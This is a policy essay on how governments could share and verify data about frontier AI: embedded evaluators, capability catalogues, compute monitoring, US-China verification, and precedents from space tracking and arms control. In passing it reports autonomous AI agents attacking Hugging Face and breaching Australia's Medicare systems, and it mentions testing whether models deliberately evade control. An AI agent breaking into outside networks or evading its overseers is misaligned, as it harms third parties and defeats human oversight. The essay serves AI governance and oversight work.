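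Orbital predictions also get worse with time, but at a rate the catalogue-keeper can estimate, and a new observation corrects them. AI progress, however, comes in jumps. When Cotra made her forecasts for the year, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, 2.4 times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have been 1.6 times as long. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was about the same as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

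A keeper would have to test the best new models about every two months to hold the understatement below a factor of 1.5. That looks feasible for narrow tests, since CAISI and UK AISI had their first Kimi K3 results in a week. Testing on long tasks is harder, because someone has to design the tasks and time people doing them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. After details of the attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam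 Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic was the first to let evaluators in, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had begun work there. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

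METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the published estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. Readers could not see much of the reasoning behind that estimate.

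METR did an earlier review on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) notes that Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. Evaluators with deeper access probably learn more that a company wants to keep secret, so they may be able to publish less of their evidence.

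OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | six staff with employee-like access | no veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs its confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
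| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The other terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which adds that OpenAI decides on requests for more access. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

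Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. The assessments at OpenAI focus on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards catch them, so they would add few entries to a catalogue of capabilities, even if the company redacted nothing.

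### Why unreleased models are the hardest case

Two premises of the argument from space tracking are that others can observe the tracked object without its owner's consent and that they can check the data. Both hold well for open-weight models, because any government can download one, run its own tests and compare the results with CAISI's. Both hold only partly for models behind a company's service. Another government can repeat many tests through an ordinary account, but not those that need the safeguards off. Britain has run such tests on American models alongside the American government, but a rival government would be much less likely to get the same access.

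Neither premise holds for unreleased models. All the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI named in the autumn are private organisations, and each works under an agreement with the company that named it. Transluce's agreement rules out publishing the results that a catalogue of unreleased models would need.

Companies have sometimes been more open. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. Redactions removed no important evidence, apart from a few cases that METR noted. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR was studying the risk of misbehaviour, not ranking the models by ability.

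A warning is more useful if recipients have time to act on it, so the most useful warnings would be about unreleased models, which other governments are least able to test. A government that learned what Kimi K3 could do might urge small organisations to strengthen their networks, but nobody could recall the model once its weights were public. If the warning were about an unreleased model, the developer could delay the release or add safeguards, and software makers would have more time to repair the flaws that the model had found.

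A model withheld from the public can still be dangerous, because the company's own staff and agents may be using it. Withholding it also makes the public record less accurate. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a new entry based on the public model understates the company's abilities by a factor of about 1.8, at METR's doubling rate. An estimate of the company's compute would not correct this, because it would not show whether the internal model exists or what it can do.

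## Whether rival states would share AI monitoring data and believe it

A government that learns of a danger from AI may prefer not to tell a rival, and the rival may not believe a warning. The United States has little reason to withhold warnings about collisions in orbit, because debris from anyone's collision can hit American satellites and a finished warning reveals few secrets. Both reasons for sharing are weaker for AI, and how much weaker depends on the danger.

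### Which dangers reach a country that stays silent

Among the dangers from AI, an engineered disease is most like space debris, because it can harm countries other than the one where it starts. If American evaluators found a way to get several companies' models, including Chinese ones, to help make a pathogen, and told only the American companies, an attacker could still use a Chinese model and the outbreak could still reach the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, lists methods of testing whether models can help make pathogens among the most valuable things the two countries could share, along with tests of whether a model can deliberately evade control.

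The incentive to share is more mixed for loss of control. An agent with internet access can attack computers in any country, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, but one that misbehaves only inside its developer's network harms nobody abroad. Foreign developers would still like to hear about such a failure, because they train their models in similar ways and may run into it too. The state sharing the data, however, gains only if the same failure abroad would have spread.

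A flaw in widely used software affects everyone who runs it, but a government may want to keep the flaw secret so it can use it for spying. The US National Security Agency did this with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. A month later, criminals used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Governments don't have this reason to keep a debris cloud secret, because they can't save it for later use.

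By contrast, a country that reveals its economic or military lead loses part of that advantage, and only the country behind wants to be warned about it.

| Danger | Would it reach a country that stayed silent? | Reason to stay silent anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered disease | yes, by contagion | a full warning may teach the method |
| Agent outside its developer's control | often, if it can reach foreign computers | embarrassment, and a clue to how good the model is |
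| Flaw in shared software | yes, if the country uses the software | spies may want to use it |
| Fault in a rival's own systems | rarely | the rival bears the cost |
| New military or economic ability | no, the sender is the one that has it | the rival would respond or catch up |

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* argues that preventing large AI catastrophes is in everyone's interest because geography would not contain them. This is true for the top rows of the table. But a government that wants to prevent catastrophes does not always have an interest in telling others about the problems it finds, since it can often repair its own models without doing so.

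A small calculation separates the cases. Suppose two governments agree to warn each other of dangerous new capabilities. Let f be the share of the warnings that one of them expects to send, c the cost of sending one and g the gain from receiving one. If a warning does its sender no other good, joining pays when

(1 − f) × g > f × c

A country that is usually ahead, and expects to send nine warnings out of ten, needs each warning it receives to be worth more than nine times what it loses by sending one. Now let s be the benefit to the sender when the recipient avoids a harm that would have spread. The condition becomes

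(1 − f) × g + f × s > f × c

If the leading state gains more than it loses by sending warnings, it should send them even if it never gets one back. The United States is in roughly this position with space tracking. The same may be true for warnings about engineered disease, but a state gains almost nothing by telling others about its own AI progress.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes the same point about a hypothetical American and Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. He thinks such an exchange is plausible when neither side expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a big enough lead would be permanent, the cost c is enormous and the leader has no reason to take part. He does not claim to know which case holds. American and Chinese officials don't know either, and that uncertainty is a reason to want warnings, because a government that might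 be overtaken would benefit from them.

### The case against telling a rival

A warning can reveal how the sender found out. If Washington told Beijing that a Chinese company was training a dangerous model at an unremarkable site, Chinese investigators would look for an informant or a tapped cable. In space tracking, the US military avoids revealing its methods by sending warnings without the underlying radar measurements.

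A warning can also help a rival catch up. If a report says that an American model finds flaws in web browsers on its own, a competitor learns that this is possible, which is often valuable when deciding where to invest. Even safety research may flow mostly from the United States to China, since the Carnegie Endowment describes technical work on frontier safety as long established in the United States and newer in China.

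A shared catalogue could also serve as a list of targets. If it recorded which data centre held a company's best model weights, it would be useful to thieves and, in a war, to people choosing what to bomb. Companies also have their own secrets to protect. A developer that expected its incident reports to reach a Chinese competitor would write shorter ones, so sharing abroad could leave the home government knowing less than before.

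ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some American critics oppose AI talks with Beijing altogether. They argue that Beijing has a long record of deception, in arms control and elsewhere, and would use the talks mainly to complain about export controls. The article concedes that this may be true.

### Delay, summaries and tiers

The strength of each of these objections depends on the kind of data, and a catalogue-keeper can weaken most of them by changing what it releases and when. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) sort joint research by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They found that research on verification and on shared protocols was among the more suitable for cooperation.

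States could share capability data after a delay, so that rivals gain little from it. If Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the United States released its results on American models eight months late, Chinese developers would learn little about what is achievable that their own models had not already shown them. Any warning in those results would also be eight months late, so the data would be useful for tracking trends but not for responding to an agent that is currently inside someone's network.

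Summaries, like the anonymised yearly ones that California plans, give companies only limited protection because very few companies train models at the frontier. If a summary mentions a theft of model weights and only four companies had weights worth stealing, a rival with other intelligence may be able to identify the victim.

Sharing data in tiers is more promising, and TraCSS already does this. If an AI model found a software flaw, every government could learn at once that the flaw existed and which program to update. The program's maker would get the technical details, and nobody abroad would learn which model had found the flaw. The locations of large data centres are already public, but a shared catalogue should leave out which model is stored where.

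Cryptography might one day let states share a result without sharing the data behind it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine. A developer could prove to a rival government that its records contain no training run above an agreed size, and the government would see only that answer. It would not learn whether other chips existed whose records had been left out.

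Each of these methods removes information from the warning, often the evidence for it. When a government removes its sources so that it can send one safely, the rival state has less reason to believe the warning.

### Three inspections or seven

A rival state has particular reasons to doubt shared monitoring data. A false alarm could persuade it to shut down a useful system or search its own laboratories for a problem that isn't there. When CAISI publishes a poor result for a Chinese model, Chinese readers can reasonably be wary because American companies sell competing models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, note that talks between the two countries are also taking place amid accusations of AI theft.

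Governments have had to decide before how much uncertainty to accept when monitoring each other. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley stresses that no technical expert had produced either number. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and inspections were also an opportunity to spy.

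An invented example shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of which were secret tests. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have about a 28% chance of catching at least one test with three inspections, and about a 55% chance with seven. Good seismic clues would improve both figures. But whether a 28% chance of exposure is enough to deter a state from cheating depends on how much exposure would harm it, and whether a 45% chance of missing every test is tolerable depends on how much the state would gain from five secret tests.

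The two sides never closed the gap between three and seven inspections, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checks.

Parties to an AI agreement would likewise have to decide how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats a facility of 10,000 H100 equivalents as large enough for outsiders to detect. That figure comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site outsiders could detect. Ten sites of 10,000 H100 equivalents each could carry out the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run worked through earlier.

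Opponents of an agreement will emphasize such gaps. In the test-ban debate they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how much it mattered in practice depended on assumptions about geology, construction and secrecy, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects the same dispute over split training runs.

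He also describes a loop that could make the problem worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic critics on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear. AI speeds this up, because better analysis lets a monitor extract more from data that looked harmless when the other side handed it over. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could turn its chips to military work.

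Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the one fact in question from everything around it, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He regards it as conjecture whether this can be done against a determined state. His other proposal is easier to carry out and seems to me the better place to begin. Both sides would test the methods together before either has a negotiating position to defend. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that ended up in the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI is moving too fast to allow that much time.

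During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China worried that countries with the best satellites and spies would use their own intelligence to demand inspections of everyone else, and it argued for a high bar for approving inspections. The treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve one. A catalogue of AI built on American satellite images would invite the same objection.

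### A joint paper on verifying AI commitments

In November 2026, researchers based in the United States, Britain and China jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which describes what might satisfy both sides. Drawing on lessons from earlier cooperation, they begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "Every model we trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP took this test before release" could be checked, unlike "Our models are safe", because it specifies the models, the test and the deadline.

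They then set out three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The difference is easiest to see by asking what a sceptical government would have to trust, and the methods discussed earlier fall roughly into place under the three names:

| Approach | Methods that seem to belong to it | What the doubter has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
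| Oversight-based | audits, inspections, embedded evaluators, interviews with staff | the people, and the access they had |
| Proof-based | cryptographic proofs about records or test results | the mathematics, and that the records are complete |
| Infrastructure-based | network taps, power sensors, secure processors, location checks | the equipment, and whoever built it |

Inspections and cryptographic proofs have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them. An inspector can notice an unlisted room full of chips, which a proof about the listed chips would not reveal. But an inspector cannot see what the chips are computing, whereas a proof can establish that a particular calculation took place.

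Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they don't present any arrangement as ready for the two governments to adopt. Finding one would take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The human methods could start soonest, but they are awkward for rivals because inspections by people are the most intrusive option and the most like spying.

One technical obstacle is that Beijing is unlikely to accept a sealed American processor inside a Chinese data centre, and Washington is unlikely to accept a Chinese one in an American data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a way around this by recording fingerprints of the data that enter and leave a cluster. These are short codes computed from the data, which no longer match if someone later alters the data. They could show that an operator had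 not rewritten its records, but not that all its chips were in that cluster.

Chinese scholars have made similar proposals of their own. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Outsiders could check these records without learning anything about the model's weights. Dong accepts that no technique will remove politics from such checks.

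The United States and China do not have to be friendly for shared monitoring to work. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense for each side only when it is confident that the other is restrained too. Sharing warnings requires less trust. A government can act on a tip from someone it distrusts, as Services Australia did when it checked OpenAI's report, provided that the tip is easy to check and acting on it does little harm if it is wrong.

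*How to Catch a GPU* cautions that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may prevent an agreement before technical limits do. This applies to all the technical work, including the paper's own. The paper does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States wanted to learn more about Chinese AI while revealing less about its own. It proposed the incident channel with China and expected the two sides to compare their tests of advanced models. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington issued no parallel statement when Beijing announced the AI dialogue as an outcome of the May summit. In September the Heritage Foundation's *Potential Topics for the Washington Summit* (2026) urged the administration to judge the next meeting by whether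 it strengthened American leverage and avoided strategic concessions, not by the number of agreements.

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American policy institute. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Vice President JD Vance gave the usual reason for hesitating when he was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

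Washington moved faster with its allies. In mid-November, days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American-led initiative on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Park (2026) reports on the South Korean news site iNews24 that they promised to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage, and that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign soon afterwards. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the pact creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

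The pact makes sense for its purpose, since thieves do steal chips and model weights. It also gives the allies a place to exchange data on where chips go. But a group that exists to keep technology away from China is a poor place to start sharing warnings with China, and a member such as Britain would need to know what information from the group it could pass on.

China objects to groupings of this kind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for a global framework based on consensus and for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and was collecting encouraging statements, so its selection is one-sided,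 but the speech does show that monitoring and early warning are among China's stated aims. Xiao (2026), also of Tsinghua University, argued in Foreign Policy that talks cannot end the strategic competition but could manage shared risks and keep the competition from causing a crisis.

China's position has practical support too, since several of its leading developers publish their model weights, which most American companies do not. Beijing would also gain from a framework that works by consensus, which would give it a veto, and from one that weakened export controls, which would help its companies buy chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. That objection would apply less to an exchange of warnings, which would not fix any country's rank, though a published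 catalogue of capabilities would show where each country ranks.

Most other countries have few AI secrets to lose and depend on others for both the technology and the warnings. Many have aligned themselves with the countries that supply the technology. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the grouping had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and that 35 economies signed its statement on AI opportunity in June. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines among the members. Bean also reports criticism that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

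Such countries can take part in the United Nations without choosing a side. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that a verification method that many states accepted could give them a common source of information and help spread the benefits of AI. However, this approach needs the participation of the countries that have the models. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* predicts that American hostility to global AI governance will increase China's influence in international organisations, and warns that those organisations may matter less as a result.

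Close US allies are not guaranteed a warning. Australia, which has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, learned of the Medicare breach from an email OpenAI sent to an address for tip-offs.

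## Four ways to organise shared AI monitoring

Australia's experience with the Medicare breach is a good reason to settle in advance who collects data on AI and whom they have to warn. Space tracking and arms control offer four arrangements that governments could copy:

- Single keeper: one state collects the data, maintains the catalogue and signs agreements with others, as the United States does through Space Command.
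- Pool of states: several governments combine their national systems, as the members of EU SST, the European Union's tracking programme, do.
- Company pool: firms pass their own data to a shared clearing house, as satellite operators do in the Space Data Association.
- International body: states set up an organisation with its own inspectors or sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that listen for nuclear explosions.

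| Precedent | Who pays | Who sees the raw data | Who can dispute an entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Space Command | American taxpayers | the US military and its closest allies | anyone can complain, but the command decides |
| EU SST | the EU and member governments | members, as far as each sensor's owner allows | members with sensors of their own |
| Space Data Association | member companies | the clearing house, in confidence | the company that supplied the data |
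| IAEA | member states | the agency's inspectors, under secrecy rules | the inspected state, before the agency's board |
| CTBTO | member states | every member state | any member, using its own analysis |

### Gleason's three models

In 2022, Michael Gleason of the Aerospace Corporation compared arrangements like these as ways for countries to see for themselves whether others were following voluntary rules of good behaviour in space. He argued that such rules take hold once about a third of the world's states, or some 60 countries, accept them. The United States then had 28 data-sharing agreements. Other states would hesitate to condemn anyone based on American data that they could not check and had not helped produce.

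Gleason rejected mutual on-site inspections as too intrusive and expensive for rules that nobody has to follow. That left him with three models:

- In the extended unilateral model, allies rely on what one power observes. This is the single keeper. He also puts EU SST here, because its members trust a system they control, though it is a pool of states.
- In the multilateral model, a treaty organisation does the checking, as the IAEA does. This is the international body.
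- In the open model, universities, campaign groups, amateurs and commercial trackers check on governments. A company pool fits here only partly, because its members share data with each other and not with the public.

Gleason judged that the extended unilateral model would suit America's friends but not everyone else, who would have little say in it and little insight into how it worked. A treaty organisation would be more credible, but too costly and slow to negotiate just to support voluntary rules. Open checking is cheap, but the observers use different formats and standards, and companies can exaggerate what they see while keeping their methods secret. He therefore recommended a hybrid that accepts data from the American and European systems, companies and civil society.

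His evidence is weaker on what countries do with the data. Only some of the states that have agreements with the United States publicly condemned Russia when it destroyed a satellite in 2021, so access to good data does not guarantee that a government will object publicly.

Gleason also left Russia and China out of his framework because both can monitor space themselves. The same reasoning would apply to large AI data centres, which China can photograph. It does not apply to incidents or unreleased models, because China can see no more of what happens inside an American laboratory than Australia can.

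One of his examples of a loose international arrangement could work for AI incidents. Under the International Charter on space and major disasters, approved emergency agencies can call a confidential number at any hour and get free satellite images. The members mostly contribute in kind. In an AI version, a government whose systems were under attack from an unknown agent could call one number, and developers and AI institutes on duty would help identify the model. This would not need a treaty or a permanent catalogue, but it would help only governments that already knew something was wrong.

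### One state or several

A single keeper is the quickest arrangement to set up, because only one government has to decide. In AI, it is best suited to tracking compute, because the US government already holds export records for many of the chips, and other countries can check entries on large sites against satellite images they buy themselves. For incidents and capabilities, the keeper would know most about its own companies, which it has the most reason to protect. The arrangement fails if the keeper stops the service, as the White House proposed for TraCSS, or leaves things out without saying so.

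A pool of states is harder to shut down than a single operator. In EU SST, France and Spain both run centres that issue collision warnings, so one could continue if the other stopped. A pool also suits capability tests on open-weight models, since several governments can run the same tests separately and compare results. The international network of AI institutes has agreed on methods for this but keeps no shared list of results.

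Pools tend to fail because members are cautious and may hold back their most sensitive data. If ten states share everything, 45 pairs of members must trust each other, whereas a single keeper with nine partners has nine relationships to manage. Pools also tend to consist of members already on friendly terms. *Sharing Operational Risk Information in the Space Domain to Facilitate Norms Development* (Reed, Stilwell and colleagues, 2022) points out that groups such as EU SST and the Space Data Association share data only among their own members, and argues for sharing across the whole space community.

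### Companies that share with each other

The satellite operators Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES founded the Space Data Association. A contractor compares the positions and planned manoeuvres of members' satellites in confidence, so members don't have to show their plans to competitors. Members have a direct reason to take part, because an operator that hides a manoeuvre puts its own satellite at risk.

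The Frontier Model Forum does something similar for part of AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. As far as outsiders can tell, members decide case by case what to report. Satellite operators, by contrast, send the association routine data, so a gap is easier to notice.

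A developer's incentive to report also depends on the kind of incident. A method of bypassing one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so a developer that reports one can hope for similar reports in return. But if its agent breaks into an outsider's network, telling competitors mainly embarrasses the developer. A company pool therefore suits flaws that several developers share, and would probably miss many of the incidents that other governments most want to hear about. It fails if a large member leaves or if all the members prefer not to report. Governments would learn only what the companies passed on, and no Chinese company was among the Forum's founders.

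### Inspectors and sensors

IAEA monitoring starts with each state's declaration of its nuclear material. Inspectors count and measure the material and rely on seals and cameras between visits, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the agency's first rules, from around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

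The agency has been better at finding violations than at ending them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says it uncovered undeclared enrichment sites in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. In Iran's case, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes more than two decades of unresolved ambiguity. The agency relies on the consent of the states it inspects, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI equivalent would face the same limit.

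Inspectors from an "IAEA for AI" could count the chips that AI models run on, much as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges. Critics often object that AI is intangible software, but this is true only of the models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that inspectors have no comparable way to measure what a model can do. An international body is therefore best suited to monitoring compute, and would need developers' help with almost everything else.

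The CTBTO's sensors work without an inspector's visit, and a dispute in 2026 showed how far their data can settle an argument. In February the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denied (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The network can detect test explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which an ambassador cited the CTBTO's finding against the American claim.

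On 17 February a US official put the event at magnitude 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO confirmed the same day that its stations had recorded two very small events at the time in question, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. Its earlier statement that it had detected no test meant only that there was no test large enough to identify. Its data could narrow the dispute to very small explosions but could not resolve it.

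Inspectors on the ground might settle such a case, but they cannot go until the treaty enters into force. For now they can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Meanwhile, the United States set off conventional explosives underground in September to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

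### A 500-megawatt site that nobody declares

Suppose satellite images show a large new data centre in a country other than the United States or China, and its owner declares nothing. Analysts count about 300 chillers like those at Colossus 2, which suggests roughly 500 MW of computing equipment. That could mean 240,000 to 580,000 H100 equivalents, depending on the chips. With about 360,000 H100s, the site could complete the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run from the earlier example in under four weeks, but it could just as well be answering chatbot users' questions.

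Baker and colleagues separate finding a hidden data centre from accounting for what a known one does. At this size, all four arrangements would probably find the site, but they differ in how they would account for what it does.

If the United States were the single keeper, its officials would search export records for the chips. If the chips were American, Washington could question the seller and refuse licences for any more. If they were Chinese, it would have little beyond images and intelligence. Washington would decide which partners to tell, and might tell nobody if the site was doing secret work for the US government. A host country that thought an entry was wrong could only protest.

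In a pool of states, one member might contribute images, another customs data, and a third what its diplomats had heard. Their estimates of a site's power would differ, perhaps 360 MW from one and 700 MW from another, and the catalogue should list both. Several governments could then approach the host country together. But if the pool required unanimity, a member could hold up the entry for a site owned by one of its companies.

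The members of a company pool might know the most about a site but disclose little of it. The chipmaker knows what it sold, and a developer renting the site knows what it runs there. But their contracts probably forbid disclosure, and the chipmaker wants to keep its customer. The pool would have no entry for the site unless the owner or a tenant joined. Epoch AI would be more likely to publish an entry because it doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation.

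An international body could ask to inspect the site. If the host had agreed to inspections, the body's inspectors could count the chips and check the owner's records of their use, though the owner might erase evidence from the machines before they arrived. Of the four arrangements, only this one has a formal way to find out what the site is for. If the host had not agreed to inspections, the body could only describe the site to its members and ask them to act, much as the IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

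A government could get much of the benefit by combining two of these. National analysts or Epoch AI could find the site, and an international body could find out what was being done there if the host let it in.

### How to bind a catalogue-keeper

Whoever keeps the catalogue could stop sharing it, censor it or get it wrong, and recipients need some protection against each of these.

Notice before withdrawal is the simplest safeguard. A state can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice. For a compute catalogue, a year is probably enough time for recipients to hire analysts and buy images, though not to build a radar network. The keeper also has to promise to keep updating the catalogue during that year and to hand over a copy at the end, or the notice will help recipients very little.

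Every keeper will leave something out, but it can publish its criteria. For example, it could say that it omits sites run by its own armed forces, and report each year the total computing capacity it has withheld. Outsiders could compare that figure with estimates of the chips sold worldwide. The check would be crude, because those estimates are uncertain enough that a keeper could hide a few per cent of the world's chips.

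A recipient can protect itself against false entries by checking a sample of the catalogue against a second source. If five entries in a catalogue of 100 data centres were false, a government that bought images of 20 sites chosen at random would have about a 68% chance of photographing at least one of the five. Looking for omissions is much harder, because the government would have to search places that aren't in the catalogue.

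Reed and colleagues also suggest a technical safeguard, a shared digital record (a "permissioned blockchain") that shows who posted each item and whether anyone later altered it. A keeper could no longer alter past entries unnoticed, but it could still post false ones.

Intelsat, the satellite communications venture that the United States and its allies created in 1964, offers a precedent for shared voting. Members' votes reflected how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5% however many countries joined, so it could always block a decision. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed another 12.5% from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so it needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and contracts, the extra requirement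 fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

The Americans got this favourable deal quickly, and in return promised to renegotiate it. From 1973 the new agreement capped their share at 40%, and the American company that had managed the system handed it over by 1979, as Forethought recounts. A catalogue-keeper could offer similar terms. It might decide routine matters alone at first, but need its partners' votes to cut off a member, change the criteria for omissions or close the service. The terms would also set a fixed date for renegotiation.

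These votes should cover the catalogue's rules but not its entries, because a vote cannot change facts such as the size of a data centre. The CTBTO avoids the problem by giving every member the data and letting each judge for itself. Intelsat also had limited success in bringing rivals together. The Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971, and China might well prefer its own catalogue to a minority vote in an American one.

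### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most demanding proposal of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a coordination problem in which no state wants to build such a system and lose control of it, but none wants to fall behind its rivals.

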